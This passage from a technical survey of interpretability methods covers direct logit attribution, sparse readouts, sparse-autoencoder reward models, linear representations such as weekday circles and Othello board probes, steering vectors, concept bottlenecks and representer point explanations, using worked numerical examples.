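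*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that some heads in a model trained on Sudoku lower the logits of digits already present in a particular row, column or box. To check this, the researchers replaced one head's output with its mean. The logits of illegal moves rose by 1.43 on average in the columns the head was supposed to cover, and fell by 0.17 in a control comparison. This agreement between the attribution and the intervention is better evidence than the attribution alone.

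#### The fixed divisor

Removing a component would change the divisor, so w·cₖ/r only approximates the component's direct effect. In the earlier example with s = (3, 4) and weights (0, 1), the logit was 1.13. Suppose s is the sum of a = (3, 0) and b = (0, 4). With the divisor fixed, a's share is 0. But without a, the divisor would be 2.83 and the logit 1.41, so the actual effect of a is −0.28.

Baroni and colleagues measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 sequences. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. In the version without normalisation the error was zero, because the two quantities are then mathematically identical. The models without normalisation predicted text slightly worse than the best comparison models. They are also similar but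 not identical to the originals, so an exact split of their outputs is only indirect evidence about the original models.

The error for a component equals the rest of the logit, before division by r, multiplied by the change in 1/r. The error should therefore be smaller for a contrast between two tokens with similar logits than for a single large logit. This is another reason to prefer contrasts, although we can't tell from the 49% figure how much they would help.

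#### Effects through later layers

Direct logit attribution also leaves out a component's effects through later components. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks the sources of error for heads in early layers. Normalisation is the least serious, followed by later attention heads that amplify or cancel the head's output. The most serious is a later MLP that must transform the head's output before it favours the answer, since such a head could be essential and still have a direct share of zero.

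A large direct share can also overstate a component's effect on the output. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which later heads erase the output of an early one. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to a head in layer 0 and together removed about 91% of its output. When the researchers hid the early head's output from them, most of the erasure stopped. The direct shares of the early head and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70, so large contributions with opposite signs were mostly cancelling.

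They then looked for prompts on which the early head seemed important. One prompt ended with "either on the top or on the", and the model's best guess was "bottom". The head's direct share favoured "bottom" over "top". But replacing the head's input with unrelated text barely changed this share, so the head was not using the prompt to choose "bottom". The shares of other high-scoring heads changed a lot under the same test.

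A mean baseline would have revealed this, because a share that is the same for every input becomes zero when its mean is subtracted. Janiak and colleagues recommend using varied prompts and adding activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input and measures how the output changes, including through later layers. Their example is one head in one small model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

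### Refitting a sparse final layer

A split over 2,048 features is exact but hard to read. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, an early attempt to deal with this, kept the encoder fixed and fitted a new readout with few non-zero weights. They added a penalty on the weights β to the prediction error:

λ[(1 − α)·½‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁]

The second part, the sum of the absolute values, pushes weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features with nonzero weights. They first rescaled every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, so the contributions are relative to the mean and the weights are comparable across features.

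For ResNet-50, an image classifier, about 20 to 30 features per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Wong and colleagues also tested how much accuracy remained with only the features that had the largest weights (10 for ImageNet and 5 for a sentiment task), and with only the others:

| Task | Readout | All features | Largest weights | Other features |
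|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Sentiment | dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment | sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

Chance is 50% on the sentiment task, so the five largest weights of the dense readout were nearly useless on their own, and removing them made almost no difference. Explaining that model by its "top features" would have been badly misleading. The results were less favourable to the sparse readout on a set of 10 kinds of scene. There, the dense readout did as well with its 10 largest weights as with all of them, and switching to the sparse readout lowered accuracy by 6 points.

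In another test, people saw five features and their weights for an unnamed class and picked which of three images they thought the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse readout and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The sparse split was therefore easier to use, at least for this task.

Fitting a sparse readout creates a new model, so splitting its output may not explain the original readout. When two features are correlated, the sparse fit may keep one and drop the other, even if the original readout relied on both. Wong and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier designed to avoid bias treated words for identity groups as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to one toxic comment lowered its score from 0.51 to 0.45, below the threshold. But they tested this with the sparse readout in place,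 so the result is good reason to suspect that the original readout has the same bias, but doesn't show that it does.

### Reward models with a linear head on sparse features

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers train the language model to get higher scores. Usually the score is a linear function of a dense representation, so its terms are hard to interpret. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the readout on the strengths of a sparse dictionary instead:

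r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations halfway through Llama 3 models, discarded the layers above, and attached a linear head that computes the reward from the autoencoder's features. The 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 of these features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. Because the reward depends only on the features, it can be split over them exactly, with no reconstruction error.

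Each training example was a pair of responses to the same prompt, one of which people had preferred. The loss depends on the difference in reward between the two, Σᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − zᵢ′). This difference also splits over features, which shows why one response scored higher than the other. The learned weights included 0.00080 for a feature active on calculations and programming, and −0.00088 for one active on harmful advice. GPT-4o wrote these feature descriptions, and they could be wrong even if the split is accurate.

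Changing wᵢ by δ changes the reward by δzᵢ, so it has no effect on responses where feature i is inactive. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Rewards for preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution for all other responses barely changed. Some of this follows from the arithmetic, so the experiment mainly tests whether the feature is active on the right responses. The test is not very strict, because the comparison group mixes rejected responses to safety prompts with responses to all other prompts. A rise in rewards for unsafe responses could be hard to see in the combined distribution. In principle, developers could also adjust the weights for individual users.

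The largest model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models rank responses correctly, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for an open model with more parameters. Making the reward easier to split therefore did not obviously make it worse, but the baselines differ in many ways, and the ablations are more informative. The score was 68.4 when a randomly initialised encoder of the same size replaced the sparse one, so the pretrained features helped.

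Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder's encoder but kept training the layers below it. The activations that reach the encoder are therefore no longer the ones the autoencoder learned to reconstruct, and a feature's meaning may have drifted. Zhang and colleagues rightly guarded against this by obtaining their descriptions from the final model. *SAFER* (2025) avoids the problem by applying a sparse autoencoder to an intermediate layer of an already trained reward model. This leaves the original model intact, but its reward is then not a simple weighted sum of the sparse features.

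### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

A sparse autoencoder normally looks for patterns in activations. But a feature can be very active and have little effect on the output, or lower it. CODEC, the method that Melander and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, looks for patterns in contributions instead. It works as follows:

1. Choose a single number to explain, usually the highest logit.
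2. Use integrated gradients to compute every hidden unit's contribution to that number.
3. Add up the contributions within each channel, a group of units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image.
4. Repeat for many images, and train a sparse autoencoder on the results.

Each dictionary vector, or mode, is then a group of channels that tend to push the output up together. (The main analyses use only positive contributions.)

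Melander and colleagues applied this to successive layers of ResNet-50, using 50,000 images. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer, so most active channels mattered little for a given decision. The modes were also more closely correlated with image classes than modes found from activations, particularly in intermediate layers. Some of this is expected. In the last layer, for example, the contributions to the highest logit are h multiplied by the weights of the predicted class, so they contain information about the prediction that isn't explicit in h alone.

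The interventions are more convincing. For the class "black widow", removing the top 2% of channels from the two most relevant modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. Across classes, choosing channels by contribution worked better than choosing them by activation. The difference was clearest in the later layers of a vision transformer, where removing the channels chosen by activation hurt other classes more than the intended one. The most active channels there apparently lowered the score of the class they were associated with. For large language models, Melander and colleagues have so far measured only the resources needed to compute contributions.

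At a linear readout, the contributions CODEC computes are just wᵢ(hᵢ − baseline), so the method is most useful in earlier layers, where a unit's effect can't be read from the weights.

### How the encoder computed each feature

All these splits start from h or other internal activations. The sum is exact at a linear readout, but we can't tell from it what made a feature large or how the output would change if the input changed.

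In the XOR network introduced at the start, the input (1, 1) gives h = (2, 1), and the contributions are 2 and −2. Switching one input off changes h to (1, 0). The first feature counts the inputs that are on, so its contribution falls from 2 to 1, but the second contribution rises from −2 to 0, and the output rises from 0 to 1. The first feature's positive contribution doesn't mean that switching an input off lowers the output, because both features depend on the same inputs, and seeing that dependence requires the encoder's formula.

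CODEC can trace a mode's contribution back to pixels by multiplying derivatives through the encoder. These derivatives describe small changes around one image, and a larger change can switch units on or off, as it does in the XOR network.

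## Whether the hidden features stand for concepts

A feature's contribution is useful as an explanation only if the feature stands for something a person can name. The output is linear in h, but that doesn't imply that the model's concepts are directions in h, as a network that names the day of the week shows.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

Number the days from Monday (k = 0) to Sunday (k = 6), and suppose the encoder puts day k on a circle of radius 1, at the angle 2πk/7:

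h = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

If the readout has one row per day, equal to that day's h, the logit for each day is the cosine of the angle between it and the true day. This is 1 for the true day, 0.62 for its two neighbours, −0.22 for days two steps away and −0.90 for days three steps away. The true day therefore always gets the highest logit, and the logits are exactly linear in h.

But no single direction encodes the day. Along the first coordinate, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62. Tilting the direction by 10 degrees breaks the ties, but the days then come in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. No single vector means "one day later" either. Each step from one day to the next has length 0.87 but points in a different direction, and the seven steps add up to zero.

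Narrower concepts do have directions in this network. For example, "it is Monday" has one, because Monday's logit exceeds 0.8 only on Mondays. So whether the network represents the day linearly depends on whether we treat the day as seven yes-or-no questions or as one quantity with seven values.

### The strong, weak and causal forms

People use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" for claims of very different strength. Lee and colleagues distinguish these:

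- **Strong:** networks represent all of their features as directions. One counterexample refutes this.
- **Weak:** networks represent some of their features as directions. No counterexample refutes this, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question wasn't one of the "some".
- **Causal:** this form concerns pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". The differences between such pairs share a direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

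The causal form comes from Park and colleagues, who showed that its parts fit together under a suitable definition of lengths and angles. Their argument relies on the log odds being linear in the last hidden layer:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (w_queen − w_king)

The difference between two rows of W is therefore a direction along which one word becomes more probable relative to the other. This is true of any two words, even unrelated ones such as "queen" and "carburettor", so the equation alone doesn't show that "female" has a direction. For that, the differences between "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and other such pairs must be nearly parallel, which has to be measured.

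Jiang and colleagues add a theoretical argument that softmax and the usual training loss encourage linear structure. Both proofs cover only the last layer, so they don't support a probe or steering vector at an earlier layer such as layer 15. The experiments that Lee and colleagues survey tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has a full explanation for this.

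Lee and colleagues propose that a testable claim must name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The feature has a linear representation in that layer if some linear function of the layer's activations predicts it, on that dataset, with an average error below a stated tolerance. To claim that the model also uses the representation, researchers have to change it and observe the expected change in the output.

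The weekday network shows why a claim about linear readout has to name the feature. A linear function with a threshold identifies Monday without error, but the best linear fit to the day's number, from 0 to 6, explains only 66% of its variance. The dataset matters too. Lee and colleagues cite a result in which adding and subtracting GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

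### Storing a concept and reading it

A network can store a concept linearly in a form that no linear function can read accurately. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make this precise. Features have a linear representation if h is a sum of fixed vectors,

h = Σⱼ zⱼaⱼ

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the input and aⱼ is its representation vector. They allow linear access if every feature i also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ. Substituting the first formula into this product gives

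bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

The last sum is interference, the effect of other features on the measurement of feature i.

The weekday circle packs seven yes-or-no features into two dimensions, which works as long as only one is active. If a text mentions Monday and Wednesday, and h is the sum of their vectors, those two days each get a logit of 1 − 0.22 = 0.78. Tuesday gets 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.25, so the readout picks Tuesday even though the text never mentions it.

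Choosing better probe vectors can sometimes remove the interference. Garg and colleagues use the features "cat" and "happy" as an example. Let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). If we use a_cat as its own probe, a happy text without a cat scores 0.6 for "cat". The probe b_cat = (1, −0.75) scores 1 on a_cat and 0 on a_happy, so it measures "cat" without interference from "happy". Similarly, b_happy = (0, 1.25) scores 1 on a_happy and 0 on a_cat.

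So one concept can have two directions, one for writing it into h and one for reading it. Adding the writing vector a_cat to h raises the "cat" reading by 1 and doesn't change "happy", but adding the reading vector b_cat raises "cat" by 1.56 and lowers "happy" by 0.94. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each feature's two vectors are almost perpendicular while all the representation vectors are nearly parallel. This case requires long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each feature's two directions nearly coincide.

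#### How many dimensions this takes

When there are more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. Suppose there are m possible features, at most k of them are active in any input, and their strengths lie between −1 and 1. A classical result shows that if the decoder can be any function, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover the strengths. The decoder that achieves this finds the set of strengths that would produce the observed h and has the smallest sum of absolute values.

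Linear decoding needs far more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that a number proportional to k² log m is enough and that, apart from extreme cases, at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The k² arises because the errors that k active features cause in a probe's output can all have the same sign. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ then has to be below about ε/k. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow like (k/ε)². The factor log m makes the condition hold for every pair of features at once.

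Their proof also shows that about 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions are enough. For a million features (m), with 10 active (k) and an error of at most 0.5 (ε), that is about 22,000 dimensions. With 100 active, it is 2.2 million, more than the million needed to give every feature its own dimension. These numbers are large enough for even the worst combination of active features. In ordinary inputs, positive and negative interference would partly cancel, so a probe that only has to be right on most inputs needs fewer dimensions.

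Earlier layers are followed by nonlinear layers, which could in principle use nonlinear decoding that needs fewer dimensions, but the last hidden layer is followed only by the linear readout. A nonlinear probe can therefore recover a concept from h even when the readout can't use it well to compute the logits. Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds when each probe includes a constant and an increasing activation function.

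### Weekdays in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders by similarity and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups placed the days of the week and the months around separate circles in calendar order.

They then tested whether models use the circle, with 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 equivalent prompts about months, the models answered 125 and 143 correctly. They also moved the state at the day's token to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole state. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered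 only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

This is good evidence against the claim that every concept is a single line. It doesn't rule out a broader version of the claim, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, because the circle lies in a plane, which is also a linear subspace. A linear probe with two outputs can read the position on the circle.

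It is less clear that points between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the state slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced this shift in Llama 3.1 8B but found it was small. Stating the hour moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much.

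Their intervention is stronger evidence. On prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the difference between "late" and "early", outside the plane of the weekday circle, changed the predicted hour by 1.1 hours in one direction and 1.8 in the other. Time of day therefore does seem to have a direction in this model, almost perpendicular to that plane.

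Gupta and colleagues also tried sentences that mention two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." In the toy network above, adding the vectors for Monday and Wednesday gave Tuesday. The language model mostly avoided this problem. Its states stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days, and were closer to the centre when the sentence was less certain. When the two days were two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43, while the angle to the nearest day hardly changed.

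Pushing the state around the circle at layer 2 changed the model's later activity in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. The researchers conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This seems right for weekdays, although part of the step pattern comes from the logits of the weekday names. It also isn't certain that low sensitivity, meaning slow change in later activity, marks the states a model normally uses. Days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

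### Board positions in Othello

Whether a network's features appear to stand for a concept can depend heavily on how one defines the concept, as research on an Othello-playing network shows. The network is a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves from earlier moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could recover the board from its activations, while linear probes did poorly. This looked like evidence that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

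Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels that their probes predicted for each square. They replaced black, white and empty with mine, yours and empty, from the point of view of the player about to move.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
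| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely label for each square and move number gives 61.8%, so the linear probe for black and white learned little. This is because of a version of the XOR problem from the start of this report. A disc that is "mine" is black on one player's turns and white on the other's. If "mine" and "whose turn it is" each have a direction, the colour is an exclusive-or of the two, which a linear probe can't compute. Someone who tried only black and white, the natural labels for a human spectator, would have wrongly concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

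A probe's success can also be misleading, because a flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the representation. Lee and colleagues describe control tasks, which test how well the same kind of probe does when its success can't come from the representation. Nanda and colleagues used a related control by applying their linear probe to a transformer with random weights, where its accuracy was only 34–37%.

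They also tested whether the model uses its representation of the board to predict moves. In 1,000 positions, they added probe directions to the model's state to flip a disc, then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. In the other experiment, which erased a disc, the average was 0.02, compared with 2.73 without the intervention. These results are very direct evidence for a linear concept.

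Even so, the model's representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. Late in the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, so the model probably has shortcuts that don't require the whole position. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without supervised probes. This strengthens the case that such models learn the board, but it is weaker evidence about whether they represent it along directions.

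Nanda and colleagues give another example in which the answer depends on the definition. A neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects would represent distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly. Squared distance appears in Newton's law of gravitation.

### Concentric codes in recurrent networks

Relabelling doesn't work in every case. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. The networks had to store the whole sequence in one state vector, and a linear readout with softmax produced each output symbol.

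They first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position. If one exists, copying its contents from another sequence should change only the symbol that the network repeats at that position. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Neither kind of subspace worked in the smallest networks, although these networks repeated at least 95% of the sequences without error.

The smallest networks use the same directions for every position and store position by scaling each symbol's vector by a factor that depends on its place in the sequence. Decimal numbers work similarly, with 4 followed by 7 becoming 4.7 and 7 followed by 4 becoming 7.4. Both digits lie on the same line, and reading the first one requires rounding, which no linear function can do. To test this, Csordás and colleagues replaced a symbol by subtracting its vector and adding another symbol's vector, both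 scaled for the position. The table gives the success rate of each intervention.

| Hidden units | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Scaling by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, even for networks whose output is linear in the state. The readout only requires the next symbol to be linearly accessible at each step, so the rest of the sequence can be stored in another form. Networks with enough room for separate subspaces learned linear codes, which suggests when to expect them. But the task is artificial and the networks are tiny by current standards, so the experiment can't show how common such codes are in language models.

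### When steering fails

If a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, adding a vector along that direction should produce more of the behaviour. Researchers usually compute this steering vector by averaging the activations on examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that don't. Adding the vector often works on average, but the effect varies widely between inputs, and on some it is the opposite of what was intended.

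Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering is unreliable in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and also when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

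The weekday circle shows how this can happen. To steer towards "one day later", the recipe would average the seven steps from each day to the next. The model in this example represents the days well and each step is large, but the average is exactly zero because the steps point in different directions and cancel out.

The correlations are consistent with Braun's explanation but don't establish it. Training differences would also point in different directions if the examples were noisy or if the model hardly represented the behaviour. A more decisive test would be to check whether a nonlinear edit of the same activations succeeds on the datasets where steering vectors fail.

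Braun also compared seven kinds of training prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. So a steering vector can work without being the unique direction of a concept. At the last hidden layer, for example, two vectors that differ only by a direction in the readout's null space have identical effects. Adding a vector v there also changes the logits by the same amount, Wv, for every input, so the variation in how inputs respond to steering must come from elsewhere, such as the nonlinear layers after the one where the vector is added, or how close the model already was to changing its answer.

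### Training the last layer to match named concepts

Developers can train the last hidden layer to contain concepts instead of searching for them in a finished network. In a concept bottleneck model, people label the training examples with named concepts, and training pushes each coordinate of h towards one of the labels. A linear readout then predicts the output from these coordinates alone. Any split of the output over features depends on the choice of coordinates, which the labels settle. A user can also correct a concept that the model got wrong and see how the prediction changes.

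The main weakness is leakage, where a coordinate carries information beyond its label. Suppose surgeons operate on a certain fracture in young patients but not in old ones, and "fracture" is the model's only concept. The true label can't predict surgery, because it is 1 for both age groups. But the encoder can output slightly different scores for them, and a readout with a large weight, y = 100h − 94.5, can amplify the difference:

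| Patient | Score for "fracture" | Logit for surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Young, with fracture | 0.99 | 4.5 |
| Old, with fracture | 0.90 | −4.5 |
| No fracture | 0.01 | −93.5 |

Every prediction of surgery is right, and so is every concept once we round its score. The standard penalty for an inaccurate concept is the negative logarithm of the score given to the correct label. It is 0.11 for the old patient and 0.01 for the young one, which is small enough to accept for the gain in accuracy.

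The explanation is still wrong. The fracture contributes 99 for the young patient and 90 for the old one, so the split attributes the entire difference between them to the fracture, which they both have, when the real reason is age. Correcting a score can also turn a correct prediction into an incorrect one. If a doctor confirms the old patient's fracture and sets the score to 1, the logit rises from −4.5 to 5.5 and the model predicts surgery. A practical test is to replace the predicted scores with the true labels on held-out cases. If the output becomes less accurate, the readout was probably relying on something other than the concepts.

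Training the encoder and readout together encourages leakage, because the error on the output reaches the encoder. Developers can avoid this by training the encoder on the concepts first and then fitting the readout to its scores, but leakage can still occur. If fractures are harder to see in older bones, the scores will still vary with age, and the readout can learn to use that variation. Fitting the readout to the true concept labels instead of the scores prevents it from learning this, and rounding the scores at prediction time removes the extra decimals.

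These remedies reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In the example, no readout from a fracture label that is either 0 or 1 can determine which patients will have surgery. Adding age to the list solves the problem here, but developers often don't know what is missing. Adding unlabelled features to carry the remaining information can restore the accuracy, but the share of the output that comes from those features is as hard to interpret as the output of an ordinary network.

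## Splitting an output over the training examples

When the hidden features have no clear meaning, an explanation can point to training examples instead, because anyone can look at a photograph or read a comment without knowing what the coordinates of h stand for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) showed in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that an output is exactly a sum of contributions from the training examples if training penalises large readout weights and continues until those weights stop changing.

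### The representer theorem

Take a readout with one output, and absorb the constant c into w·h as before. Training example i has a representation hᵢ, an output yᵢ = w·hᵢ and a loss Lᵢ, which measures how far yᵢ is from the target. Training minimises the average loss plus an L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ > 0:

(1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ‖w‖²

The derivation takes three steps:

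1. Differentiate with respect to w. Let L′ᵢ be the derivative of example i's loss with respect to its output. Since yᵢ = w·hᵢ, the gradient is (1/n) Σᵢ L′ᵢhᵢ + 2λw.
2. Set the gradient to zero and solve for w. This gives w = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ, with αᵢ = −L′ᵢ/(2λn).
3. Take the dot product with a new representation h. This gives w·h = Σᵢ αᵢ(hᵢ·h).

Each term αᵢ(hᵢ·h) is the representer value of one training example. The coefficient αᵢ is the same for every new input. The dot product hᵢ·h measures how similar the example is to the new input, but also grows with the length of either vector.

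The theorem holds for any encoder and at any weights where the gradient is zero, even if they aren't the best possible weights. It does need the penalty, because with λ = 0 the w term drops out of the condition in step 2, leaving Σᵢ L′ᵢhᵢ = 0. If the penalty doesn't include c, c stays outside the sum as a separate term.

A different penalty also changes the result. Wong and colleagues make their readouts sparse by adding the absolute values of the weights to the penalty, which puts an extra term into step 2. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* extends the theorem beyond the L2 penalty.

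### A worked example

Let the loss be half the squared error, so L′ᵢ is the output minus the target. Setting n = 2 and λ = 0.25 makes 2λn equal 1, so αᵢ is the target minus the output. The first example has h₁ = (1, 0) and target 1, and the second has h₂ = (1, 1) and target 0.

Setting the gradient to zero gives w = (0.4, −0.2). The outputs on the two examples are 0.4 and 0.2, so α₁ = 0.6 and α₂ = −0.2. As the theorem requires, 0.6 × (1, 0) − 0.2 × (1, 1) = (0.4, −0.2).

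For a new input with h = (2, 1), the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The dot products with the two training examples are 2 and 3, so the representer values are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and −0.2 × 3 = −0.6.

The weights (1, −1) would fit both examples exactly, but the penalty pulls the weights towards zero and leaves an error on each example. Each coefficient measures how strongly its example still pulls on the weights at the end of training, when the examples' combined pull balances the penalty's.

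### Positive and negative values

A training example with a positive representer value raises the output, and one with a negative value lowers it. Yeh and colleagues call these examples excitatory and inhibitory, respectively. They argue that inhibitory examples are especially informative because they show why a network did not choose a class. For a picture of a rhino, the most inhibitory examples for the class "rhino" included similar-looking elephants and zebras.

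The sign alone is less informative than this suggests. A classifier has a separate coefficient for each class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the coefficient of an example for class k is (1 − pₖ)/(2λn) if k is its label and −pₖ/(2λn) if it isn't, where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k on that example. If the features come from a ReLU layer, hᵢ·h is never negative, so the values for the class "rhino" are positive or zero for examples with that label and negative or zero for all others, and only their sizes give information beyond the labels.

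### Explaining a model that is already trained

Most trained networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. The penalty may have been absent, and the last layer has usually not settled completely. Yeh and colleagues therefore fit a new readout to the old model's outputs. With the checks added, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the encoder, and record hᵢ and the model's own output for every training example.
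2. Starting from the existing W, fit a readout to those outputs, not to the labels, with an L2 penalty. For a classifier, the loss is the cross-entropy between the old and new probabilities.
3. Continue with a precise optimiser, such as L-BFGS or gradient descent with line search, until the gradient is almost zero.
4. Compute the coefficients αᵢ.
5. Check stationarity by comparing the fitted weights with Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ.
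6. Check reconstruction by comparing Σᵢ αᵢ(hᵢ·h) with the original model's outputs on held-out inputs.

When λ is small, the stationarity check requires a very small gradient, because the difference between w and Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ is exactly the gradient divided by 2λ. With λ = 0.001, a gradient of only 0.01 leaves a difference of 5. In the worked example, stopping at w = (0.5, −0.2) puts one weight off by 0.1, but the error in the split is much larger: the coefficients are 0.5 and −0.3, which make Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ equal to (0.2, −0.3).

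The reconstruction check detects a different failure, in which the penalty makes the new readout disagree with the old one. A smaller λ reduces the disagreement but makes the fit slower and the coefficients more sensitive to an incomplete fit. Crabbé and colleagues found that representers gave poor reconstructions in their experiments.

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that these examples produced the weights. The refit uses the model's own outputs as targets and never uses the labels. The same procedure could be run on inputs the model never saw in training, and it would split the new readout just as exactly. *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) explicitly allows for this in its version of the refit.

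The split is also not unique. With 50,000 examples and 512 features, the hᵢ are linearly dependent, so the coefficients can change in at least 49,488 independent directions without changing w. Tsai and colleagues show that all these choices give the same output for every input. They use the coefficients that come from the derivative of the loss. This is a sensible convention, but other coefficients would give an equally exact split.

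### The tests on images

Yeh and colleagues first refitted VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.001. The correlation between the model's probabilities and those computed from the representer values was almost 1, on both training and test images. The whole procedure took less than a minute. The high correlation is good evidence that the refit worked, but not that the examples are good explanations, because the split is exact at any stationary point. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the correlation gives little information about the few in between.

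In a second test, they trained a logistic regression to tell cars from horses after flipping 40% of the training labels, which lowered test accuracy to 0.55. A simulated user then checked the training images in order of coefficient size, corrected any wrong labels and retrained the model. Over five random splits, the user found as many wrong labels this way as with influence functions, an older method for estimating the effect of training examples, and the retrained model had higher test accuracy than with influence functions. Both methods did better than checking the images in random order.

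The result is useful for cleaning data, but it tests only one of the method's two factors, the coefficient. The coefficient is large when the model fits an example's label badly, so the user was in effect looking at the examples with the largest errors. The ranking did not use the similarity hᵢ·h, which is supposed to tie an explanation to a particular input.

A third case did involve particular inputs. A network trained to recognise animals misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory examples for "antelope". These images showed antelopes next to a larger animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and were labelled as the other animal. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the network learned to suppress "antelope" from these images, and they recommend cleaning the data or allowing several labels per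 image. Their explanation is plausible, but relabelling the four images and retraining would test it more directly.

The method's clearest advantage is speed. On CIFAR-10, computing influence functions for one test image took 267 seconds on average. Computing representer values took 0.1 seconds per image, after a one-time refit that took 7 seconds.

### The same examples for every input

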